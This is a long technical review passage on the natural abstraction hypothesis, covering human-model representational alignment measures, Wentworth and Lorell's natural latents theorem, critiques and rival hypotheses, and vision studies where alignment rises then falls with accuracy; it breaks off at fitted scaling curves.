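# What trends in human–model representational alignment imply for the natural abstraction hypothesis

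## The hypothesis and the measurements it is tested against

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world allows low-dimensional summaries, that many kinds of learner converge on the same summaries, and that human concepts are largely among them. John Wentworth developed it in a series of online posts motivated by AI safety. Much of the relevant evidence comes from a separate literature, in which cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers measure how closely the internal representations of neural networks match human judgments about pictures and words. Researchers usually call this match human–model alignment. The term covers only concepts and perception, and a high score implies nothing about whether a system's goals are safe.

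A gas in a sealed box shows what a low-dimensional summary is. A complete description of the gas lists the position and velocity of every molecule, six numbers for each. But its temperature, volume and amount are enough to predict how hard it will push on a piston. Collisions between molecules magnify small uncertainties about their paths until the details are useless for prediction, while the total energy stays the same. Temperature is therefore one of the few properties of the gas that still help predict its effects far away.

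Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts, as Erik, Leon and Lawrence note in *Natural Abstractions*, a long summary and critique of his work:

- *Abstractability*: for most systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds the information that matters far away from it. A few numbers do for the gas.
- *Convergence*: different learners find the same summaries. An alien engineer or a neural network that had to predict the piston would arrive at temperature too.
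- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people already use. What people mean by "hot" is, near enough, the quantity in the equation.

Some parts of the hypothesis can hold without the others. A system might allow many equally good summaries, in which case abstractability holds but convergence may not. Different machines might also learn very similar concepts that no person has.

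The argument for convergence starts from what learners need to predict. Erik and colleagues give the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The movement of each of the cat's hairs has effects that are soon lost in noise, so the mouse gains nothing by tracking them, but it does need to track the cat's position and direction. These would matter just as much to an animal with different aims. If most learners must predict roughly the same things, and only some summaries are useful for predicting them, then most learners should end up with similar summaries. The argument alone does not settle how similar they should be.

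Researchers in AI safety care about the answer because they would like to read what a system is computing. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, argues that if even very capable systems reliably use roughly human concepts, there is no fundamental barrier to interpreting their internals and perhaps even to editing their goals. Shared concepts also matter for telling a system what to do. People want things like the welfare of their families, rather than particular arrangements of atoms. A family is a high-level structure, so a machine can use an instruction about families only if it has something close to that concept. AISafety.info considers a specific doctrine, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but thinks some parts of human values, and some of the concepts they depend on, are better candidates.

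### Representations in models and in people

A neural network's representation of an input is the vector of internal activations it produces for that input. At a given layer, a photograph of a cat produces one list of numbers and a photograph of a dog produces another. The angle between these two vectors is a measure of how similarly the network represents the two images, and a smaller angle means greater similarity.

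Nobody can read such a vector out of a person, so cognitive scientists typically infer people's representations from their behaviour, according to the survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky et al., 2023). One old technique, multidimensional scaling, uses people's similarity judgments to place items on a map, with items judged alike close together. The result is a similarity structure, which records how alike each pair of items is. A network's vectors yield the same kind of record, so researchers can compare people with networks even though a brain and a network have no parts that can be matched directly.

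### The odd-one-out task

Numerical similarity ratings are hard to compare between people, because one person's five may be another's three. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out that participants in this task need not share a scale or be able to say how similar two things seem to them.

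Much of this work draws on THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 object concepts, all of them concrete things with an English noun. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used the first large set of odd-one-out choices among three of these objects, with 1.46 million responses from 5,301 online workers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) brought the total to 4.70 million. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so even the larger collection covers fewer than one in two hundred.

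To fill in the rest, researchers fit an embedding, a short list of numbers for each object that together predict the choices people made. The best-known embedding uses SPoSE, a method from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). SPoSE allows no negative numbers and favours lists that are mostly zeros, so that each number can represent how much an object has some property, such as being colourful or animal-related. The first collection gave 49 such dimensions and the larger one 66. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses the embedding as the human reference space against which it compares language models.

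Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which the model's odd item is the one people chose. Random guessing gives 33.3%. The highest attainable accuracy is well below 100% because people disagree. Unlike "cat, dog, candelabra", the triplet "knife, table, candelabra" has no obvious answer. If 60 people in 100 pick the knife, no model can match more than 60 of them on that triplet. Hebart's group collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets to estimate the overall limit, called the noise ceiling. From these responses, Muttenthaler and colleagues report a noise ceiling of 67.22% (± 1.04 points). A score of 50% is therefore about halfway between chance and the noise ceiling.

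The ceiling is an estimate. In the 2023 paper, Hebart and colleagues give 68.91% for the original data and 68.74% and 67.67% for two newer sets. These differences are too small to change how we read a trend. The paper also reports that when the same person saw the same triplet twice, their answers agreed 86.34% of the time. That is probably too high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later. Even so, much of the apparent noise in the 67% figure seems to come from stable differences between people. The "human concept" in these scores is an average over people who do not quite share it, which is a mild problem for human-compatibility even before any model is considered.

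The choices also don't determine how many dimensions the average has, because two rather different lists of what people attend to fit them about equally well. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) describes the 4.7 million judgments with 35 dimensions, while SPoSE uses 66. The 35-dimension model predicts 63.97% of unseen choices correctly, compared with 64.12% for SPoSE.

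### One triplet, step by step

For a network, the task begins with the cosine similarity between each pair of vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosines below are invented for illustration.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Exponential | Probability of being the most similar pair |
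|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.80 | 2.23 | 0.49 |
| cat, candelabra | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| dog, candelabra | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.24 |

The model's choice depends only on the second column. Cat and dog have the highest similarity, so the candelabra is the odd one out. If the human participant also picked the candelabra, the triplet counts as a match. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so cosines of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10 would give the same result.

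The last column turns similarities into probabilities with the softmax rule, which divides the exponential of each similarity by the sum of all three:

p(cat, dog) = exp(0.80) / (exp(0.80) + exp(0.20) + exp(0.10)) = 2.23 / 4.55 ≈ 0.49

That probability is low for such an easy case because a cosine can never exceed 1, and the softmax of three such small numbers is fairly flat. If the vectors have length one and all their lengths are doubled, every dot product grows fourfold. The similarities become 3.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the probability rises to 0.87, but the choice doesn't change.

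### Probes, similarity tables, neurons and pixels

A *linear probe* is a linear map fitted to a model's representation to test whether some information can be read from it. Muttenthaler and colleagues multiply every image vector by a single matrix, which they adjust to make people's choices as probable as possible under the softmax rule, with a penalty on large entries. They then score the result on objects not used in the fitting. When accuracy is low before the probe and high after it, the network has the information people use but weights it differently. Because the probe is fitted to human answers, its success shows that a human-like structure can be recovered from the network, but not that the network uses it.

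*Representational similarity analysis* correlates two tables of the similarity between every pair of items, one for the model and one for people. Muttenthaler and colleagues apply it to two collections in which 20 participants each arranged images on a screen, placing similar ones close together. They use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs from least to most similar.

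*Neural predictivity* compares models with brain recordings instead of behaviour. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which fits a linear map from the units of each model layer to recordings from neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The map from the best-fitting layer is then used to predict recordings left out of the fit, and the score reflects how much of their variation it explains.

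*Feature-importance maps* show which parts of an image a decision depends on. In ClickMe, an online game that Linsley and colleagues built, participants highlight the regions that help identify an object. The researchers calculate how strongly a network's decision responds to small changes in each pixel, and correlate the resulting map with the human one for each image. A network that recognises a fish by the water around it may well sort fish correctly in the odd-one-out task and still score poorly on this measure.

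A model can therefore closely match humans on one measure and not on another. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler et al., 2025) raises the related concern that a single summary score gives the degree of a match but not the properties that produce it. For example, a person and a network may both pick a candelabra as the odd one out of three objects, the person because the other two are animals and the network because they are furry.

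### Four shapes of trend

An alignment trend is how any of these scores changes as models grow in size, training data, accuracy or general capability. For vision, the trend was upward in the years after 2012, when deep networks took over image recognition. Networks that classified objects more accurately also predicted the responses of monkey neurons better. Other trends are flat. Muttenthaler and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.099 between odd-one-out accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark for image classification. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared three Gemma language models, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, and found that size made little difference to how closely their similarity patterns resembled people's.

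A trend may also climb and then level off. If it levels off at the noise ceiling, that is because noise in the data prevents higher scores, but a plateau well below the ceiling needs another explanation. Finally, a trend may rise and then fall, as Linsley and colleagues report for neural predictivity once models pass roughly 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

The choice of what to plot alignment against matters as much as the choice of alignment measure. Model size, amount of training data and accuracy usually increase together, but an alignment score can rise with one and stay flat against another. A plot that mixes model families also mixes training objectives and settings, so when Muttenthaler and colleagues compare models by parameter count, they treat only those within the same family as directly comparable.

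### A claim about the world, scored against people

All these scores compare a model with people or monkeys, but the hypothesis is primarily a claim about the world. For the gas, physicists can work out which quantities matter at a distance without asking anyone what "hot" means to them. The scores include no such independent answer for cats and candelabras. Theorists have proposed mathematical criteria for one, such as natural latents, but odd-one-out accuracy and related scores don't use them.

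A low score is therefore hard to interpret. The network may have missed a summary that exists, or human similarity judgments may reflect human needs more than the structure of things. The network and the person may also have the same concepts and disagree only about which differences matter most, since a network could tell cats, dogs and candelabras apart without error and still group them by colour. In that case, the low score would be little evidence against the hypothesis.

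High scores are ambiguous too, because a network can come to resemble people by copying them. People take the photographs, write the captions and choose the category labels from which many networks learn. The choice of test items also biases the results. Hebart and colleagues list among the limitations of THINGS that its concepts represent American English, so it includes only objects for which English speakers already had a noun. A natural summary that nobody has named could not appear in the data, even if many networks had found it.

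## Stating the hypothesis so that a trend can count for or against it

High and low alignment scores are both ambiguous, so a trend in them can test the hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicts what should happen as models change. The published wordings leave much open. Wentworth's original statement, reproduced on LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, says that low-dimensional summaries of physical systems are "exactly the high-level abstract objects/concepts typically used by humans". *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a set of slides by Wentworth, claims this only of most human concepts. One human concept that no other learner shares would count against the original statement, but the weaker claim could still hold if there were hundreds of them.

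Neither wording explains when a brain and a network have the same concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical answer for a simple case. Alice and Bob each build a model of the same environment, and their models give every possible observation the same probability. The two models may still use quite different hidden variables, called latents. The question is when Alice can be sure that, whatever latent Bob uses, hers is a function of it, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

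### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell split what Alice and Bob observe into two parts, X1 and X2. These could be two well-separated chunks of the gas in the sealed box.

A latent Λ *mediates* between X1 and X2 if the two are independent given its value:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

The bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls. One set helps predict the other, but only because it is evidence about the bias.

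A latent Λ′ is *redundant* if either part alone determines it, meaning there are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). For example, the colour of a bicycle frame is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the frame, since any one patch shows the colour.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. X1 is itself a mediator, because someone who knows all of X1 learns nothing more about it from X2, but it is no smaller than what it should summarise. A constant is redundant but carries no information. A *natural latent* has to meet both conditions. The temperature of a gas very nearly does, because any chunk of the gas gives the same reading, and given that reading, the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about the molecules in another.

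### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. When both conditions hold exactly, X1 and X2 are independent given any value of Λ, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. Both of these equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A variable can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value, so each value of Λ allows just one value of Λ′.

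Real systems meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem has to allow for errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure these in bits. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. It is zero if X determines Y, and 1 bit if Y is still a fair coin toss. I(X1; X2 | Λ) is the information that X1 and X2 still share at a given value of Λ, averaged over those values. The bound is then:

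H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2)

In words, the uncertainty about the redundant variable is at most the mediation error plus the redundancy errors for the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell derive their version with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter, independent proof using information theory.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so by the theorem, every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same two parts, each latent determines the other.

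Alice's guarantee requires redundancy, meaning that her latent must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone. Bob can choose either variable as his latent, since both are mediators, and Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he picks.

### A coin and 2,000 flips

Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a coin of unknown bias. Carol thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

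The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, both batches will almost certainly have heads as their median, so either batch reveals it. Their medians are likely to differ only when the bias is close to one half. Averaged over the coin's possible biases, seeing only the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

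A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. With 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Biases within 0.03 of one half make up 6% of the range, and for those biases the median is close to a fair toss, which carries 1 bit. Multiplying 6% by 1 bit gives 0.06 bits.

The theorem implies that the bias must determine the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The factor of two is larger than necessary here because Carol calculates the median from the first batch. That batch therefore determines the median exactly, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Without knowing the bias, she would have been uncertain about the median by about 1 bit.

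The median is not a natural latent, though, because it fails to mediate. If Carol knows only that the median was heads, seeing 950 heads in the first batch would still lead her to expect about 950 in the second. The exact bias mediates but is not redundant, because no batch reveals all its decimal places. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one batch but leaves more of the dependence between batches unexplained. Many everyday concepts are probably coarse in the way the median is. "Hot" is a function of temperature, but it is too vague to predict how hard the gas will push on the piston. The theorem can still cover such concepts, because it requires only that the human concept be redundant and that the model's latent mediate.

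The 0.058 bits is also an average, and nearly all of it comes from coins that are close to fair. This hardly matters to someone who picks a coin at random, but someone who searches for coins on which the two medians differ will end up with a fair coin, for which they differ about half the time. Optimisation pressure is a similar search for inputs or actions that score highly under a learned concept. It tends to find cases where that concept differs from the human one, so a small average error gives little protection against it.

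### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The theorem has four conditions that matter for comparing people with networks:

- Alice and Bob must give the observations the same probabilities. The bound tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but nobody has shown in general that small disagreements about the observations are harmless. A person and a network that have seen different things will disagree at least a little.
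- They must split the observations into the same parts.
- Bob's latent must account for all the dependence between those parts. A model that predicts or generates whole scenes might come close to this. An image classifier need only keep what separates its labels, so its latents may not mediate between anything.
- For Alice to have a natural latent, one must exist. In the exact case this happens only if X1 and X2 obey a strict constraint, such as equal temperature, and are independent given its value.

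That constraint is demanding, because if one chunk of gas reads 10°C, another must have almost no chance of reading 20°C. The earlier online post *Natural Latents: The Math* notes that if every combination of observations is possible, an exact natural latent can exist only when the parts are already independent, in which case it is trivial. In a review beneath the post, a reader lists as an open question which properties of environments and learners lead to many natural latents.

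The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many human concepts are natural latents. Nobody has tested "cat" and "candelabra" the way Wentworth and Lorell test Carol's median, and it isn't obvious what X1 and X2 should be for these concepts. For "cat", they could be two parts of one cat or two large groups of cats. In the discussion under the earlier post, a reader worried that average differences between men and women could not be natural latents, because one man and one woman don't reveal them. The reply was that the latent is the average, which is roughly the same in any large sample. This answer works, but it shows that whether something is a natural latent can depend heavily on the choice of parts.

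It is also unclear whether trained networks use natural latents when they exist. Wentworth and Lorell argue intuitively that they often should. A system that must predict one part of the world from another, and can pass only a little information between the two, would tend to pass the smallest mediator. A system that must not depend on any single input would tend to track what is redundant. They don't prove that training produces either result. They cite some evidence of convergence, including the Platonic representation hypothesis (that models converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they improve), as motivation for developing a theory, not as a prediction of it.

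### The 2023 critique

Erik and colleagues' critique predates the 2025 theorem by two and a half years, but several of its objections also apply to the theorem. It divides the hypothesis into nine claims, compared with Wentworth's three parts, and some of the nine change how a trend should be read. One is that different learners use subsets of the same pool of concepts, so a model may lack a human concept without replacing it with one from outside the pool. Another is that general-purpose learners can pick up any natural concept when they need it. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but would acquire one after a few examples.

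Under the hypothesis, the pool is also roughly discrete. A gear has a rotational velocity and a temperature, and any weighted sum of the two is just as redundant across the gear as either alone. If learners could use any such sum, they would have a continuous range of concepts to choose from and no reason to choose the same one. The hypothesis is that they use velocity and temperature rather than a mixture. The theorems that Erik and colleagues reviewed define all the redundant information at once and don't determine how it divides into separate concepts.

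They found no support in the theorems for two other central claims, that evolution or training would lead a system to use natural abstractions and that the summaries were low-dimensional. Wentworth had described the second claim as basically proven. In his reply, he conceded that he had been overexcited and had assumed, from intuitions about physics, that strict constraints would leave only a few dimensions.

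He also agreed that the theory ignored how a system encodes its concepts. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent is Alice's passed through such a function, it contains all the same information, but she could not in practice extract it. This matters for every measurement of human–model alignment, because the theorem guarantees only that a function from one latent to the other exists. The function need not preserve the angles that odd-one-out accuracy depends on, or be linear, as a linear probe requires, so a network could satisfy the theorem and still score badly.

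Wentworth was less ready to accept the objection about the choice of variables. Erik and colleagues imagine two particles on a line that are always either both on the left of some point or both on the right. If X1 and X2 are the two positions, the side is redundant because either position reveals it. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then nothing is redundant. Wentworth replied that physics favours one way of dividing things, because causes act locally and no animal senses a mixture of five distant places. Erik and colleagues answered that physicists use centres of mass all the time, and that it was hard to see which descriptions the theory would rule out and on what grounds.

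The critics seem right that something is missing here. Locality is a good reason to treat two chunks of gas as separate parts, but it helps less with the odd-one-out task, where people compare photographs of unrelated things and the question is which features they weigh.

Another complaint was that the theorems of 2023 mostly described what survives at infinite distance, where even a gear's rotation is lost in noise. Someone standing next to the gear cares about its rotation, so the useful concepts belong to intermediate distances. The error bound in the 2025 theorem works for any two parts, which removes some of this difficulty. A further complaint was that Wentworth called the hypothesis mainly empirical but had produced no major experiment in almost two years. He replied that he had run small checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments when they helped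 him find the right theory rather than to persuade others. One of the three critics later reviewed the critique and still stood by it. The critic also noted that the exchange had turned up little disagreement on specifics, though Wentworth's writing remained far more optimistic in tone.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

If natural latents are only one reason for learners to agree, other reasons could produce the same scores. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, builds a weaker claim on this, using an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because all had to swim fast and efficiently. Yet that shape also depends on having a backbone, since squid, which have none, hunt in the same water but have a very different shape.

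The post argues that learners likewise come to share concepts when they have similar data, pressures and tasks and there are not too many good solutions, and that they may diverge when any of this changes. Some pressures are nearly universal. Treating an apple as one object rather than some 10^25 separate numbers saves so much memory that almost any learner with limited memory should represent objects. Other pressures depend on the learner's scale and senses. Human concepts fit objects about a metre long and events that last about a second, and an animal that relied on smell would divide the world differently.

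This gives graded predictions about aliens. They should arrive at arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects from physics alone. If they also lived at our scale, they should have something like containers, paths and tools. They would share our concepts of chairs, money and promises only if they studied us. Networks are like the aliens who studied us, because they learn from data that people made.

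A commenter beneath the post could not see how this differed from the original hypothesis. The pressures that matter to the natural abstraction hypothesis are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and those are nearly universal. If "similar pressures" means only these, the two hypotheses are nearly the same. If convergence requires more, the commenter added, the hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting.

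The objection is fair, since the post contrasts the two views mostly by their ambitions. But the post also suggests a way to tell them apart. Researchers can hold the data and the general level of ability roughly constant and vary something else, such as the training objective or the architecture. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that the concepts should stay the same, while the convergent hypothesis allows them to shift. The post's main example is an image classifier whose concepts fit human ones on ordinary photographs but not on images altered to fool it.

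Another commenter explained the difference in terms of similarity. Colours that are close together when described by their red, green and blue content may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Natural clusters would require one natural set of dimensions, whereas convergence only requires that learners happen to use similar ones. One reply was that information theory avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on coordinates. That is right as long as the change of coordinates stays within X1 or within X2, but a change that mixes the two, such as switching to the centre of mass of the two particles, can create or destroy a natural latent.

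### Concepts that depend on the observer

The November 2024 post *Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the learners. In its example, if one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white camera, only the first will have a concept of blue. The post then varies the environment, the available memory and the goal in the same way.

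Its clearest example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black or white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and flips pixels. When the goal is to blacken the top and whiten the bottom, a program with unlimited memory can list what to do at each of the 36 positions. If long programs are penalized, a good program will instead use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If only the goal changes, so that points come from white pixels around the rim and black ones in the inner four-by-four square, the program will need "rim" and "middle" and have no use for the two halves. Two systems with the same data, senses and limits therefore end up with different concepts.

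One could protect the hypothesis by limiting it to systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. The post objects that this is close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the claim that systems share concepts if they are identical.

Wentworth's reply in the comments is the most useful statement of what would refute the hypothesis. He agreed that systems need mostly the same environment to converge. He said they don't need similar senses, though systems with very different senses need more ability to converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as science advanced. He also said the systems don't need similar pressures or goals, and he called a failure to converge when these differ one of the most canonical ways to falsify the hypothesis. However, the pressures must reward fairly general abilities, and the systems must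 have acquired those abilities.

A system could in principle avoid natural concepts by simulating every particle, but it would need exponentially more computing power or data. Wentworth claims that a system has to use natural abstractions to reason both correctly and efficiently. Weak or specialised systems may use only a few of these abstractions, depending on their senses and goals.

This deals with the pixel game, which rewards no general ability. Another commenter made a similar point by putting both players on one board. Each would then have to predict the other, and would learn the other's categories whatever its own goal. But if the only sign that a system is general enough is that it shares our concepts, every divergence can be explained as narrowness, and no trend could refute the hypothesis. Ability therefore has to be measured separately, by performance on a wide range of tasks.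 A network that only sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet categories is a poor candidate for a general system by that standard, however accurate it is, so results from such networks test the hypothesis less directly than results from general-purpose models.

### Clear, confused, crisp and alien concepts

The views so far mostly concern which conditions learners share. Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, has suggested that the stage of development matters too. In a 2019 post, Evan Hubinger described Olah's view as a curve plotting how easily people can understand a model's concepts against the model's strength.

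Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Near human ability, the concepts become crisp and much like ours. Beyond that point, models learn better concepts than people have, and they become harder to understand again as these concepts become alien.

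The rise in the middle would be some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the model would be improving by acquiring more human-like concepts. The final fall would count against the strongest form of human-compatibility, but not against convergence.

The curve is hard to test against a single trend because it goes down, up and down again, so either a rise or a fall in alignment will fit some part of it. A trend is informative only if we know beforehand which part of the curve a model is on. That is hard to determine, because a network can be better than people at naming dog breeds and far worse at almost everything else, and the curve includes no rule for combining these abilities into one position. The curve also describes how well people can understand a model's concepts, which may not rise and fall with odd-one-out accuracy.

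### What each version predicts

An alien concept can replace a human one or refine it, and the theorem helps separate these cases. Suppose a model improves and starts to distinguish forty kinds of cat. The similarities between its vectors may now reflect the kinds more than the difference between cats and dogs, and odd-one-out accuracy could fall. But the model can still distinguish cats from other animals. If "cat" is redundant and the model's latents still mediate, the human concept must remain a function of them. A fall in similarity is therefore compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it would be much more damaging if the human concept became harder to recover from the model.

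Linear probes measure recovery approximately. A linear probe may fail because the function from the model's representations to the concept is not linear, and a very flexible probe may succeed because it has itself learned the concept from the human answers. Evidence that a concept has disappeared from a model's representations would be strongest if several kinds of probe failed on a model that had otherwise become more capable.

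The table compares the versions on this basis. "Refute" applies only if the measurements are good and the models have had access to the relevant data. "Generally capable" means capable by some test other than agreement with people.

| Version | As capability increases | When the training objective changes | Under optimisation pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction hypothesis | Human concepts stay recoverable. Losing most of them in generally capable models would refute it. A fall in similarity alone leaves it untouched. | Little effect on the concepts of generally capable models. A large and lasting effect would refute it. An effect in narrow models leaves it untouched. | On a strong reading, shared concepts hold up. Lasting divergence in generally capable models would refute that reading, but not the theorem, which bounds only average error. |
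| Convergent abstraction hypothesis | Alignment grows while data, pressures and constraints stay similar. A rise or fall alone leaves it untouched. | Concepts may shift. Divergence between learners with the same data, pressures and constraints would refute it. A shift after a change of objective leaves it untouched. | Concepts may come apart. Either outcome leaves it untouched, though survival across many architectures would favour the stronger hypothesis. |
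| Observer-dependence | No fixed direction. A rise or fall alone leaves it untouched. | Concepts follow goals. Close agreement between learners with very different goals would refute it. | No direct prediction. Either outcome leaves it untouched. |
| Olah's curve | Concepts go from clear to confused to crisp to alien. Concepts that stayed crisp far beyond human ability would refute the last stage. A fall at an unknown stage leaves it untouched. | No prediction. Either outcome leaves it untouched. | No direct prediction. Either outcome leaves it untouched. |

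## Interpreting alignment that rises and then falls as models improve

The best-documented fall in human–model alignment comes from vision research. Linsley and colleagues (2025) plot three alignment scores against object recognition accuracy. All three rise at first, then level off or fall among the most accurate networks. The implications for the natural abstraction hypothesis depend on how general the fall is and what causes it.

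### Monkey neurons and diagnostic regions

Brain-Score is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from primate brains. In its data, these predictions improve as ImageNet accuracy rises to about 70%, then worsen as accuracy rises further. At the peak, the best networks explain roughly half of the variation in the responses of inferotemporal neurons.

The trend line follows only the best predictor at each level of accuracy, so it depends on which networks were submitted. The network at the turning point, VOneGRCNN, comes from a workshop paper on improving neural predictivity, while the most accurate networks were mostly built to classify images. Part of the peak may reflect this difference in aims.

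A second comparison largely avoids this problem because it uses TIMM, a public library of computer-vision models. It also uses different recordings, from monkeys that fixated on different points in each picture, so researchers could map which parts of the picture made the neurons respond. Linsley and colleagues compared the networks with people on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per picture, using results from five people who had taken a year-long test on it. Of the networks, 111 (30%) scored within the human range, and four, all from the EVA family, scored above it. Yet EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted the neurons' responses only about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

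The correlation between accuracy and neural predictivity turned negative at a network called TResNet. Among less accurate networks, neural predictivity rose with accuracy and with the amount of training data. Among more accurate ones, no design choice, including size, depth, training data and architecture, explained the differences in predictivity. The fall is therefore hard to attribute to one engineering change, though the more accurate networks may have been too similar to reveal an effect.

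*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings from only 95 sites in two monkeys, each of which saw 14 pictures. The sites lie in regions that respond strongly to faces, and ImageNet has no category for faces. But the paper found the same trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and predicting neurons in three other sets of recordings on Brain-Score, so the choice of neurons probably isn't the whole explanation. Among the 135 networks it tested on the face-region recordings, one with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as another with 84.9%.

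The third score in the 2025 paper is the overlap between the parts of a picture that affect a network's decision and the parts people highlight in ClickMe. This overlap is highest for a ResNet, a standard type of image network, that was trained to resist images altered to fool it. That network captured about half of the variation in the human maps, and the overlap drops steeply for more accurate networks.

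In an earlier version of this comparison, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested 84 networks and scaled the overlap so that 100% means a network agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. The best network scored 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only half of the networks beat a control made by averaging all the human maps, which mostly highlights the middle of the picture.

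Overlap shows where the useful features are, but not how a person or network uses them, so Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with 1% to 100% of the important pixels visible. Participants had 550 milliseconds to see each picture and decide whether it contained an animal. The researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more pixels were visible. Again, the more accurate networks tended to be less like people, and the closest match was the network with 63% accuracy on ImageNet.

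### An earlier fall in perceptual similarity

Research on perceptual similarity had found a similar pattern. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) used a task in which a person sees a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, for example one blurred and one noisy. The person picks the version that looks closer to the original. The network's choice is the version whose activations are closer to the original's. The score is the average percentage of people who made the same choice as the network. Guessing gives 50, an untrained network scores 64.3, and disagreement between people limits the score to 73.9.

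Within that narrow range, more accurate classifiers had lower similarity scores. An 18-layer ResNet had 52.0% accuracy on small ImageNet pictures and a similarity score of 68.5, while EfficientNet-B5 had 66.3% accuracy and a score of 67.2. Making the ResNet shallower raised its similarity score until it had six layers, after which both accuracy and similarity fell. Among networks beyond the peak, the correlation between accuracy and similarity was −0.84.

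The same rise and fall happened within a single training run. A 200-layer ResNet's similarity score peaked after a few passes through the training images, then fell as the model's accuracy improved. It ended 1.9 points below its peak, a drop equal to about a fifth of the distance between an untrained network's score and the human limit. Because the architecture, data and objective stayed the same, differences between model families can't explain this fall.

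The 200-layer network continued to separate the nearer and farther patches by about the same distance as training went on, so it does not seem to have learned to ignore blur and noise, as a good classifier might. The fall remained when Kumar and colleagues tried other ways of comparing activations, looked for a better layer and removed some of the network's internal connections. Training on fewer categories narrowed the gap between the six-layer and 200-layer networks but did not close it. Fitting a linear layer to human judgments reduced that gap from 1.5 points to 0.8, so almost half of it seems to come from how the networks weight information that both contain. The cause of the rest is unknown.

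These results bear only indirectly on concepts. The patches were deliberately small so that people would attend to local distortions rather than objects. A network could get worse at this task and still have a good concept of a cat.

### Scores that continue to rise

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying architecture, size and the number of pictures, instead of collecting finished networks that differ in many ways at once. They then measured how well each network predicted monkey neurons and whether it confused the same objects as primates do. Their fitted curves were:

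neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

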